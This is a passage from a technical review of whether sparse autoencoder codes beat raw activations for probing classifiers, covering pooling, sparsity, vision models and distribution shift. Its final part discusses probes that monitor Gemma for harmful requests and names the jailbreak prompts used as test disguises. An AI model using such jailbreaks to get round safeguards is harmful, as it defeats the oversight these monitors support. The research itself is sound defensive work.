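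The binarised codes scored above 0.8 and beat both a word-count baseline and a probe on the last token's activation. On toxic messages in several languages, the scores were 0.85 to 0.90 for the full code, 0.80 to 0.85 for the last token's activation and 0.75 to 0.80 for small sets of selected latents. Codes also did better at predicting whether the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B would answer a factual question correctly. Codes from the 2B model predicted the 9B model's success about as well as the 9B model's own codes did.

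The drop from the full code to selected latents suggests that the evidence of toxicity is spread over many latents, so Kantamneni and colleagues' limit of 128 latents may hurt classifier performance on such tasks. The codes' lead over x is harder to interpret, because the codes covered the whole text and the baseline covered only one token.

In Kantamneni and colleagues' pooling experiment, much of the SAE's gain from max-pooling vanished once the baseline could pool too. Their win rates match 1 dataset with last-token codes, 9 with max-pooled codes and 4 against the stronger baseline, out of the 46 in their table (they describe the sample as 60). Pooling helped some tasks and hurt others, as these AUCs show:

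| Label | x, last token | x, attention | 128 latents, last token | 128 latents, max-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy tweet | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.853 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.674 | 0.788 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.805 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.854 | 0.790 |
| Neither implies nor contradicts | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.742 |

A single word can show that a tweet is happy or hateful, and max-pooling preserves that signal. Whether an answer makes physical sense depends on how the parts of the text fit together, and max-pooling obscures this information, which the model has computed by the last token. Across all 46 datasets, max-pooled codes still score 0.010 lower on average than the raw activations x at the last token, even though they beat x far more often than unpooled codes do. Both results are possible because a win rate ignores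 the size of gains and losses.

When Kantamneni and colleagues added binarisation to their pooled probes, with the same threshold of 1, the results got worse. They did not exactly repeat Gallifant and colleagues' method, because they binarised each latent's maximum across tokens instead of its sum. A latent with a value of 0.4 on each of five tokens has a sum of 2, which becomes one, but a maximum of 0.4, which becomes zero. They also kept the limit of 128 latents.

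Pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement, since both groups examined it. To find the cause, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose fixing the data splits and using the same rules to select latents from each dictionary. Probes on raw activations would get the same labels and amount of tuning as probes on sparse codes. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest reading is that a last-token baseline exaggerates the benefit of pooled codes, by an amount that depends on the task.

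### Monitoring GPT-4o

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found more favourable results on a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents and an L0 of 64, and unlike Bricken and colleagues, they did not train it on text chosen for the tasks. They tested probes for detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and positive film reviews.

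Their usual SAE probe used the 1,000 max-pooled latents whose averages differed most between the classes. It generally beat a probe on x at the last token. For harassment, as few as 10 latents gave competitive results when training data were plentiful. Max-pooling x made the probe on x worse, as Kantamneni and colleagues also found.

The exception was film reviews, where the pooled codes did worse than x at the last token when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the model has already collected the sentiment information at that token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. Using the latents from only the last token improved the result. Using pre-activations, the encoder's outputs before it sets the weak ones to zero, made the SAE probe perform as well as x.

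With max-pooling, probes did equally well on latents and pre-activations. The maximum over a text already ignores weak values, so setting them to zero first makes little difference. The sparsity of the final code contributes little by itself. The pooled probe seems to benefit from the directions the SAE learned, along which a high value at a single token is meaningful.

A method without an SAE gave similar gains. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and then probed x at the new last token. This probe beat the ordinary last-token probe, especially with few examples, and matched the pooled codes with many. Combining the two methods gave no substantial further gain. Their explanation is that the question makes the model collect scattered evidence at the last token, while max-pooling collects it directly.

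The question requires extra computation each time, so they recommend SAE probes when computation at the time of use is limited. Their results show that pooled codes beat a simple probe on x, but not whether pooled codes beat the best low-compute probe on x. They did not test an attention-pooled probe on x, which needs neither the question nor an SAE and which narrowed the gap substantially for Kantamneni and colleagues.

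### Robots and theorems

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, compared raw activations with sparse codes in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They recorded 500 attempts at ten simulated household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. They averaged the activations, or the codes, over the latest 40 steps and used logistic regression to predict whether the attempt would fail. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUC was 0.80 for raw activations and 0.81 for codes.

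A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. To find when recovery stopped being possible, Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulation from saved moments and let the robot try again from each. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 for the sparse codes (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 for the raw activations (95% interval 0.57 to 0.74). With only 25 failures and no paired interval for the difference, this is weak evidence that the codes are better.

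The setup also favoured the SAE. It had trained on all 500 attempts, including the held-out ones, though without their outcomes. Its 2,048 latents are fewer than the entries in OpenVLA's activations, so the probe on the codes had fewer weights to fit. Success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, so either probe could predict outcomes fairly well from the task alone, and the codes could lose a good deal of information and still identify the task.

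The clearest win for sparse codes involves no trained classifier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) matched items across pairs of systems that write them differently. In one test, they took a theorem stated in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and searched for the same theorem among a few hundred written in another proof language. They represented each statement by its average sparse code in Gemma-2-9B and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity.

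Before comparing two codes, they multiplied each latent by a weight that depends on its rarity:

weight = log(N / (1 + n))

N is the number of statements in the collection, and n is the number on which the latent is active. Negative weights become zero. In a collection of 489 statements, a latent active on all of them has a weight of 0, and one active on four has a weight of about 4.6. Search engines have long weighted words this way.

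The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right theorem always comes first and 0.25 if it always comes fourth.

| Lean 4 to | x | Code, unweighted | Code, weighted | Random dictionary, weighted | Matching the text itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 | 0.865 | 0.825 |
| HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.741 |
| Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.615 |

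The weighted codes beat the raw activations most clearly when the two languages looked least alike. They also did better on the other kinds of data that Yang and colleagues tried with this model, including medical vocabularies and database tables, but by smaller margins. With Llama-3.1-8B, they did better on all but one task.

Both the learned dictionary and the weighting were necessary. Without weights, the codes did worse than x in 15 of 18 comparisons, because a few latents that are active almost everywhere dominated the similarity scores. The most dominant one was active on 99% of tokens in general text, and it is the same latent that separated news articles by length in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. The weighting can easily remove such latents because each has its own entry. In x, the common directions are mixed into every entry, and standard corrections for this helped less than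 the weighted codes did on most tasks.

This advantage does not carry over directly to probes. Logistic regression on x can be fitted to labels so that it ignores unhelpful directions, but cosine similarity uses no labels and cannot be adjusted this way. The order of operations may also matter. Yang and colleagues encoded each token before averaging, so the average code can keep a trace of a rare concept that averaging x would blur. Training specifically for matching does better still where it is available. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retrieval model of similar size, scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the theorems, although its training data may have included aligned versions of them.

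## Does a sparser code cost accuracy?

For probes that can use many latents, a sparser code usually lowers accuracy a little, and it can lower it a lot when only about ten latents are active per input. For a probe on a single latent, accuracy can stay flat over a wide range of L0, and it gets worse when L0 is very high.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

People call a code sparse either because its L0 is low or because its active latents are a small share of the dictionary (L0 divided by width). "Sparse probing" means that the probe may use only a few latents, however many are active. Each row of this invented example changes some of these quantities but not others.

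| | Width | L0 | Share of dictionary active | Latents the probe may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 5 |
| Wider dictionary | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Wider dictionary, denser code | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 5 |
| Larger probe | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 100 |

The third row has four times the L0 of the starting point but the same share of active latents. The code in the last row is unchanged, so any gain in accuracy there comes from the probe.

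The terms also vary between papers. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) uses "L0" for the share of the code's entries that are zero. For one of the paper's image SAEs, this share rounds to 1.00 with 10 active latents and 0.97 with 64. The two codes look almost equally sparse by this measure, but a linear probe classifies 69% of images correctly with 10 active latents and 87% with 64.

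### Sweeps on language models

Before comparing SAEs with raw activations, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for their chosen layer, varying the number of latents in each probe. Average test AUC rose with L0 and with the number of latents, while SAE width made little difference. They therefore ran most of their experiments on the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths. This choice favours SAEs in the comparison with raw activations, since the sparser Gemma Scope SAEs did worse on average.

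Gao and colleagues had earlier trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and scored the best single latent for each of 61 tasks. The score improved as L0 rose, then got worse, and was poor at an L0 of 512. Activations in GPT-2 small have only 768 entries, so a code with 512 active latents is hardly sparse, and many of its latents fire on a large share of tokens.

These probes read each latent's value before the TopK step sets the weak ones to zero, so the zeroing itself cannot explain the curve. Training with a different L0 must have changed the directions the encoder learned.

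Raising L0 improved single-latent probe scores but generally made the latents harder to explain. To explain a latent, Gao and colleagues took a text that activates it and cut tokens from the beginning until they had the shortest ending that still activated it. They then replaced any token that made no difference with a wildcard. They used a collection of these patterns to predict where the latent would fire in new texts. The predictions got worse as L0 rose, except at the densest setting, where many latents fire so often that predicting them is trivial.

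SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, also includes single-latent probes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and ran SAEBench on them. Their results include a sweep over L0, which the table shows for ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces x. The description score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. Absorption is a failure in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, as in the example of the latent for words that start with S.

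| L0 | Loss recovered | Description score | Absorption | Single-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.712 | 0.053 | 0.805 |
| 564 | 0.990 | 0.749 | 0.110 | 0.805 |
| 271 | 0.984 | 0.785 | 0.209 | 0.796 |
| 163 | 0.977 | 0.802 | 0.254 | 0.800 |
| 84 | 0.964 | 0.849 | 0.274 | 0.806 |

Single-latent accuracy does not change as L0 falls by a factor of 15, although everything else in the table does. Two effects may be cancelling out. As the code gets sparser, latents become more specific, which helps a probe that can use only one of them, but absorption also becomes more common, which hurts it. Accuracy was similarly flat on Pythia-160M. In a wider ReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, accuracy stayed between 0.806 and 0.819 down to an L0 of 220, then dropped to 0.776 at an L0 of 107.

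For three other designs, Ghosh and colleagues compared an L0 of about 80 with one of about 160. These are the single-latent accuracies with 500 million training tokens:

| Design | 16,384 latents, L0 80 | 16,384 latents, L0 160 | 65,536 latents, L0 80 | 65,536 latents, L0 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| JumpReLU | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.718 | 0.709 |
| Matryoshka | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.753 |

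I would not conclude from this table that L0 affects single-latent accuracy, even though the sparser code scores higher in all six comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues also trained the same designs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and among those SAEs the denser code scores higher in 10 of 17 comparisons. The narrow BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 scores 0.732, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.765 as the amount of data increases. This variation has no clear pattern and is about as large as the largest gap in the table. In Chanin's reruns, differences below 0.035 between single-latent scores were not reliable even for fixed SAEs.

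The design of the SAE seems to matter more than its sparsity. At an L0 of about 80 and the smaller width, the ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs both score 0.806, ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The ReLU SAE does this with the worst reconstruction of the four, recovering 0.964 of the loss compared with 0.985 to 0.987 for the others. But better reconstruction doesn't necessarily harm probes. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder's fixed function σ with a trainable one. This improved reconstruction at the same L0, and they report no loss of accuracy in sparse probing.

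The evidence on width is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries generally gave better single-latent scores, though a wider dictionary also has more latents to pick the best from. In the table above, the wider SAE does worse in five of six comparisons.

Two differences between the probes may explain why AUC rose with L0 for Kantamneni and colleagues while SAEBench accuracy stayed flat. First, Kantamneni and colleagues' probes could use more latents, so they could benefit from evidence that a denser code spreads across latents. Second, their probes used only the last token, whereas SAEBench combines each latent's values over the whole text. If a latent falls below its threshold at the last token, a last-token probe loses that evidence, but pooling may still recover it from another token. Tillman and Mossing's results on GPT-4o fit this second explanation, because zeroing weak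 latents made little difference once the probe pooled over tokens.

### Sweeps on vision models

Image models give a cleaner view of the whole code, because Filus and Pokuciński report full-dictionary probes beside probes on the raw embedding, the vector with which a model summarises an image. They used three models: DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and BLIP2, which learned from images and text. The task was to sort photographs into 100 categories. These are the accuracies for TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as the embedding has entries:

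| Model | Raw embedding | 10 active latents | 32 active latents | 64 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.1% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| CLIP | 89.8% | 69.0% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| BLIP2 | 96.5% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

Accuracy rises with the number of active latents for every model but never reaches the raw score. Most of the improvement comes between 10 and 32 active latents. Going from 32 to 64 adds between 0.2 and 2 percentage points.

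Reconstruction quality does not predict which model loses the most accuracy. With 10 active latents, the SAEs explain 70% of the variance for DINOv3, 71% for CLIP and 67% for BLIP2, but accuracy falls by 3, 21 and 6 points respectively. It seems that either the variance missing from the CLIP code matters more for these categories, or what remains is harder for the probe to use.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Filus and Pokuciński used one regularisation strength for every probe and stopped fitting after 25 iterations, so some probes may not have reached their best weights. The effect of dictionary width is a further hint. With 32 or 64 active latents, the widest dictionaries score within one point of the narrowest. But with 10 active latents on CLIP, BatchTopK accuracy falls from 70.9% to 56.5% as the dictionary becomes four times wider, while TopK accuracy rises from 68.4%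 to 72.1%. A tuned probe might recover part of the 21 points.

Some of the loss is probably still real, because Olson and colleagues' probes on their sparsest image codes improved when they skipped σ.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, approached the question from the other end, by removing latents from a finished code. They trained a TopK SAE with 64 active latents on CLIP embeddings, kept only the largest few latents for each image, and fitted a new linear probe to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 32 latents per image, accuracy was 0.809. With all 64, it was about 0.82. The weaker half of the active latents therefore added only about one percentage point. (Training an SAE with a limit of 32 is a different operation, since its dictionary can adapt to the limit.)

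### Why the curve can bend

The simplest problem with a low L0 is that faint evidence drops out, as b did in the (10a, b) example. It can also change what the latents represent. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three kinds of input are equally common: the first feature alone, the second alone, and both together. An SAE with two latents can give each feature its own latent and reconstruct every input, as long as both latents can be active at once.

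If only one latent can be active at a time and each feature keeps its own latent, inputs with both features have a squared error of 1, and the others have none. The SAE can reduce the total error from 1 to about 0.38 by turning the first latent towards the second feature, to about (0.85, 0.53). The error on inputs with the first feature alone rises to 0.28, but the error on inputs with both falls to 0.11. Training to reduce the total error therefore leads the first latent to represent a mixture of the two features.

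The second latent fires only when the second feature appears alone, so its AUC as a detector of that feature falls from 1 to 0.75. The tight limit has made information about the second feature less concentrated in a single latent, but a linear probe that uses both latents still detects the feature perfectly, because the first latent has a value of 0.85 when the first feature is alone and 1.38 when both are present.

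A loose limit on active latents causes a different problem. Suppose that only one of the two features is present at a time, with varying strength, and that two latents may be active. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs the input perfectly. A second dictionary, whose latents point along (2, −1) and (−1, 2), scaled to length 1, does too, but both of its latents fire on every input. Its first latent has a value of 1.49 when the first feature has a strength of 1, and 2.24 when the second feature has a strength of 3. A classifier can't identify the feature from that value alone, although a linear probe on both latents can still separate the two features. With a limit of one active latent, this second dictionary would reconstruct badly, so training would favour one latent per feature.

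How many active latents are too many? Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, which adapts an older dictionary-learning algorithm to language models, cite a classical guarantee. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two dictionary directions, measured as the absolute value of their dot product at length 1. If an activation is an exact sum of k dictionary directions, standard algorithms can recover the right ones whenever

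k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries. Among any 16,384 directions in that space, the largest overlap is at least 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active latents. If even one pair of directions overlaps by 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active latent. Recovery often succeeds well beyond worst-case bounds like this one, and the bound does not apply to an SAE's encoder. But at an L0 of 80 or more, this theory does not ensure that only one set of latents fits the activation.

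In image SAEs, latents become less specific as L0 (the number of active latents) rises. For each latent, Jacquier and colleagues took the ImageNet validation images that activate it and computed the share belonging to the most common class among them. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, this share averaged 0.244 with 32 active latents, 0.127 with 64 and 0.065 with 128.

Most of that decline is arithmetic. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 in each class, and the SAE has 8,192 latents. With 32 active latents per image, the average latent fires on

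50,000 × 32 / 8,192 ≈ 195 images

At most 50 of the inputs a latent fires on can belong to one class, so a latent that fires this often cannot score above 0.26. The ceilings for 64 and 128 active latents are 0.13 and 0.06, and the measured averages are very close to all three. An average can slightly exceed its ceiling because some latents fire less often than others. The ceiling depends on the share of the dictionary that is active, so doubling both L0 and width would leave it unchanged.

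A probe also uses how strongly a latent fires, which recovers some of the lost specificity. When Jacquier and colleagues weighted each image by how strongly the latent responded, the share fell less steeply, from 0.417 with 32 active latents to 0.224 with 128.

Deleting latents shows the same concentration at low L0. Filus and Pokuciński removed the latents that a trained probe weighted most heavily for a class, then measured how far accuracy on that class fell. Removing one or a few latents tended to lower that accuracy more in the sparser codes.

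### One latent and the whole code

A study of neutrino detection shows that single latents can give very different results from the whole code. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) examines PolarBERT, a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. The paper's SAE has 1,024 latents and an L0 of 16, and explains 99.4% of the variance.

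A linear probe on the raw vector could tell the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest, with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent qualified as a detector of these errors. To qualify, a latent had to reach an AUC of 0.75 and also pass tests on events matched for properties such as brightness, so a rejected latent could still carry some evidence. The 0.925 comes from the raw vector, so it does not measure what the code as a whole retained.

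In another experiment, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used linear regression to predict properties of the light pattern from the raw vector, from all the latents, and from selected latents. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Property | Raw vector | All latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the full-code score |
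|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the full code matches the raw vector, while the best single latent does much worse. For the concentration of charge, even the full code loses some linearly readable information. The last column may overstate the number of latents needed, because the selection method adds them one at a time and can miss a better combination.

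A probe can need 256 latents even though only about 16 are active on any event, because different events activate different latents. L0 is therefore a poor guide to how large the probe has to be.

Other properties did have their own latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues always found one for bright events with little noise in SAEs with an L0 of 8, 16 or 32 and three widths. Its AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. One latent for an event's depth in the ice had an AUC of 0.986 at the model's second layer, but the best one at the last layer reached only 0.598. For these labels, the property and layer mattered more than a fourfold change in L0.

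### A tendency with exceptions

A sparser code is not necessarily less accurate. In the four-point example, the code with one latent per point has half the L0 of the other exact code, but a linear probe can recover ab only from the sparser one. The accuracy lost at a given L0 depends on the dictionary and the label.

Probes on the whole code tend to lose accuracy as the code gets sparser. In the TopK results of Filus and Pokuciński, this happens at all three widths and for all three image models. A limit on probe size cannot be the cause, because these probes had access to every latent. The loss is steep near 10 active latents and shallow beyond 32.

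The much larger accuracy losses from single latents come mostly from the size of the probe. They matter to someone who wants to inspect a classifier's inputs, but the flat SAEBench scores suggest that raising L0 doesn't reliably reduce them. Adding latents to the probe is more reliable, though it leaves more inputs to inspect.

An experiment to separate these effects on a language model would need to train several SAEs at each L0, each from different random starting weights. It would then need to train probes for the same labels on one latent, a few latents, the full dictionary and x.

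## Does the gap grow when test data differ from training data?

In most of the comparisons so far, the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. In practice, a filter for harmful requests will also receive jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) invented after it was trained. In most tests on language models, sparse codes have done worse than raw activations on such out-of-distribution (OOD) data, although researchers had hoped they would do better. In the most direct test, the gap grew sharply.

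Researchers hoped that a probe on a few meaningful latents would have little capacity to learn accidental patterns. In an invented example, one latent has the value 3 on every harmful training prompt and 0 on every harmless one. Four other latents respond to quirks of formatting, and each has the value 2 on every harmless prompt and 0 on every harmful one. A one-latent probe that picks the largest difference in average value uses the first latent. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty on all five gives them weights in the ratio 3, −2, −2, −2, −2. Suppose that in new data the first latent behaves as before, but the quirks appear only in harmful prompts. With those weights, the five-latent probe gives harmful prompts a score of 9 − 16 = −7 and harmless ones a score of 0, so its AUC is 0. The one-latent probe still has an AUC of 1.

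But the small probe does better only because the right latent has the largest difference. If there is a single quirk and its latent has the value 4, the one-latent probe selects the quirk's latent instead. When every new prompt has the quirk, this probe gives them all the same score, while a probe on both latents still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

### Detecting harmful intent

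In the March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the hypothesis on a safety-relevant task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The label depends on what the user wants, so a prompt counts as harmful even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

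They changed both the sources of the prompts and the ways of disguising them:

| | Training distribution | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of prompts that only seem toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", two role-play prompts, an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant", "Pliny" |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in the text, ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, find synonyms |
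| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The rewrites produce prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as one asking how many words a request for a bomb recipe contains. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

The probes read layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. Taking maximums over all tokens worked slightly better than reading only the token that ends the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suggest that pooling adds little because the model has already gathered the evidence of harm at that token.

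A linear probe on the raw activation had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and just over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same distribution, but did distinctly worse on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite. The results were similar whether they chose latents by their difference in average value or with an L1 penalty.

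One possible cause was the SAEs' training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with the model. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data. This closed about half of the gap between sparse probes and the raw probe, and the best single latent came close to the raw probe in some cases. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probes' own prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference.

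### Probes on the reconstruction

Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstruction x̂ to find out whether the SAE loses evidence or only spreads it over many latents. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on x.

| SAE | Training set | Same distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

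For the original SAE, the loss is about 27 times as large on the OOD set as on new prompts from the training distribution. A drop of 0.048 from just over 0.999 means the probe misranks about one pair in 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on x.

The drop from x to x̂ is the most direct evidence that an SAE discards information a classifier needs, because neither the size of the probe nor a poor choice of latents can explain it.

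The (10a, b) example shows how such a loss can stay hidden until the data change. Suppose the label is b, but a always equals b in the training texts. The two-latent SAE keeps only a, which is enough for a probe on x̂ to predict the label perfectly on test texts where a still equals b. A probe on x also predicts it perfectly there. In new texts where a and b are unrelated, the AUC of the probe on x̂ falls to 0.5, while that of the probe on x, which puts a little weight on b, falls only to 0.75.

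However, a probe's score can drop on OOD data even if x̂ still contains the evidence, because the probe was fitted to the training prompts and may rely on something else. Training a second probe on reconstructions of OOD prompts would show whether x̂ contains the evidence. If that probe scored 0.999 on other OOD prompts, the evidence must be there. Even if x̂ had lost the evidence, the code z might still contain it, since the decoder may not pass on everything in z.

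Training the SAE on chat data recovered about half of the gap for sparse probes but only about a fifth of the loss from x̂. It may have concentrated the evidence in a few latents more than it restored missing information. The fine-tuned SAE also did slightly worse on prompts from the training distribution, but the team suspected its setup was noisy, so this difference may mean little.

The study covers one task and one model, and the raw probe's score was so high that an SAE could at best have matched it. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this difference and others in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Without this cleaning, the raw probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts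 and transferred less well. The comparison therefore leaves out a real use of SAEs, which is finding shortcuts in the data, although Smith and colleagues think other methods could have found them too.

### The living-room latent

Kantamneni and colleagues tested more kinds of shift, using eight datasets with 300 test examples each. Logistic regression on raw activations generally transferred better than probes on the SAE with about 131,000 latents. The researchers translated the prompts for three phrase-detection tasks. For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the spelling of names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The other two datasets came from existing collections of harder examples for judging grammar and for judging whether one text follows from another. The researchers did not repeat these tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

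The researchers considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The probes might have relied on latents that matched the label only by accident, or the relevant latents themselves might have failed on the new data. To test the first explanation, they took eight-latent probes for three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly. They told a language model to rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task and to put those that looked accidental at the bottom. They then removed latents from the bottom of the ranking.

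Going from eight latents to the single most relevant one raised the OOD AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the task on whether one text follows from another. It failed for the third task, which was to tell whether a historical figure was a politician. (The main text calls the change there an increase of 0.077, but this seems to be a slip, since both the appendix and the conclusion drawn from it treat the task as one that needs all eight latents.)

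These are five of the eight latents for "living room", in order of their ranking:

| Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

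Removing accidental latents recovered only 0.024 of a total loss of more than 0.35, because the best latent was itself tied to English. That latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English test set but only 0.64 in French, the same as a latent that fired on 28% of the positive sentences and none of the negative ones would have. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

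The language model had ranked the latent for scientific experiments last based on its description, but that latent transferred slightly better than any other. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that either the descriptions need work or the French test set has an accidental pattern of its own. A readable description is evidently an unreliable guide to which latents will transfer.

The living-room result does not show that the SAE lost anything, because other latents may respond to the French phrase. Someone who selects latents using only English sentences has no way to find them. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, when they studied whether Gemma 2 represents a question as answerable. They selected single latents using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested them on other kinds of question, such as equations with an undefined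 variable and questions about the age of a possibly unknown celebrity.

On questions like those used in training, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and raw probes about 0.9. Neither approach was reliable on other kinds of data. Both did well on the equations at a late layer. A few latents did well on the celebrity data, where the raw probe did badly, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The raw probe's accuracy on the new data also changed a lot when Heindrich and colleagues trained it on different samples of the same questions.

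When they searched for latents on each dataset separately, they found one with an accuracy above 80% every time. The SAE did have useful latents for the new questions, but they were often not the ones that the search on the original questions had picked. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on the original questions without beating the best single latent on the others. (Most of these results use the encoder's values before it sets weak ones to zero, so they say little about what that step discards.)

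Newer SAE designs have not removed the gap. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) repeated Kantamneni and colleagues' eight distribution-shift tests with Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes on raw activations still did better. Replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." during SAE training, to break up words that usually occur together, raised the average AUC of the SAE probes by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents and an L0 of 20, which made this a harsher test than most.

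### Shifts that also hurt raw probes

Raw probes don't usually transfer as well as the near-perfect one for harmful intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes that detect misuse for cyberattacks, and it describes robustness to distribution shift as still difficult. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that linear probes and SAEs both fail in synthetic tests with new combinations of known concepts.

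Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared two ways of testing classifiers on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. In the usual test, where each collection contributes to both the training set and the test set, logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one collection at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. Many collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can score well in the usual test just by recognising where a prompt came from.

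Under the stricter test, logistic regression on sparse codes had an AUC of 0.838, 0.074 below the raw probe. The codes came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since raw probes were slightly more accurate overall at layer 27 than at layer 31. However, the regularisation strength was fixed, which may have put the probe on the codes at a disadvantage.

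Fomin also tested which latents depended on particular collections. Let wⱼ be the weight of latent j in a probe trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when collection i is missing. The latent's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A latent's retention is its weight when one collection is missing divided by its weight when all are present, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a retention of 0.125. A value near 1 means that the latent matters whichever collection is absent, while a low or negative value marks a shortcut. Between 28% and 44% of the top latents were shortcuts, depending on the model. A classifier trained to name a prompt's collection was right 96.6% of the time on sparse codes and 89% on raw activations. Encoding seems to have made accidental differences between collections easier to detect, whereas the original hypothesis requires it to make them harder to detect.

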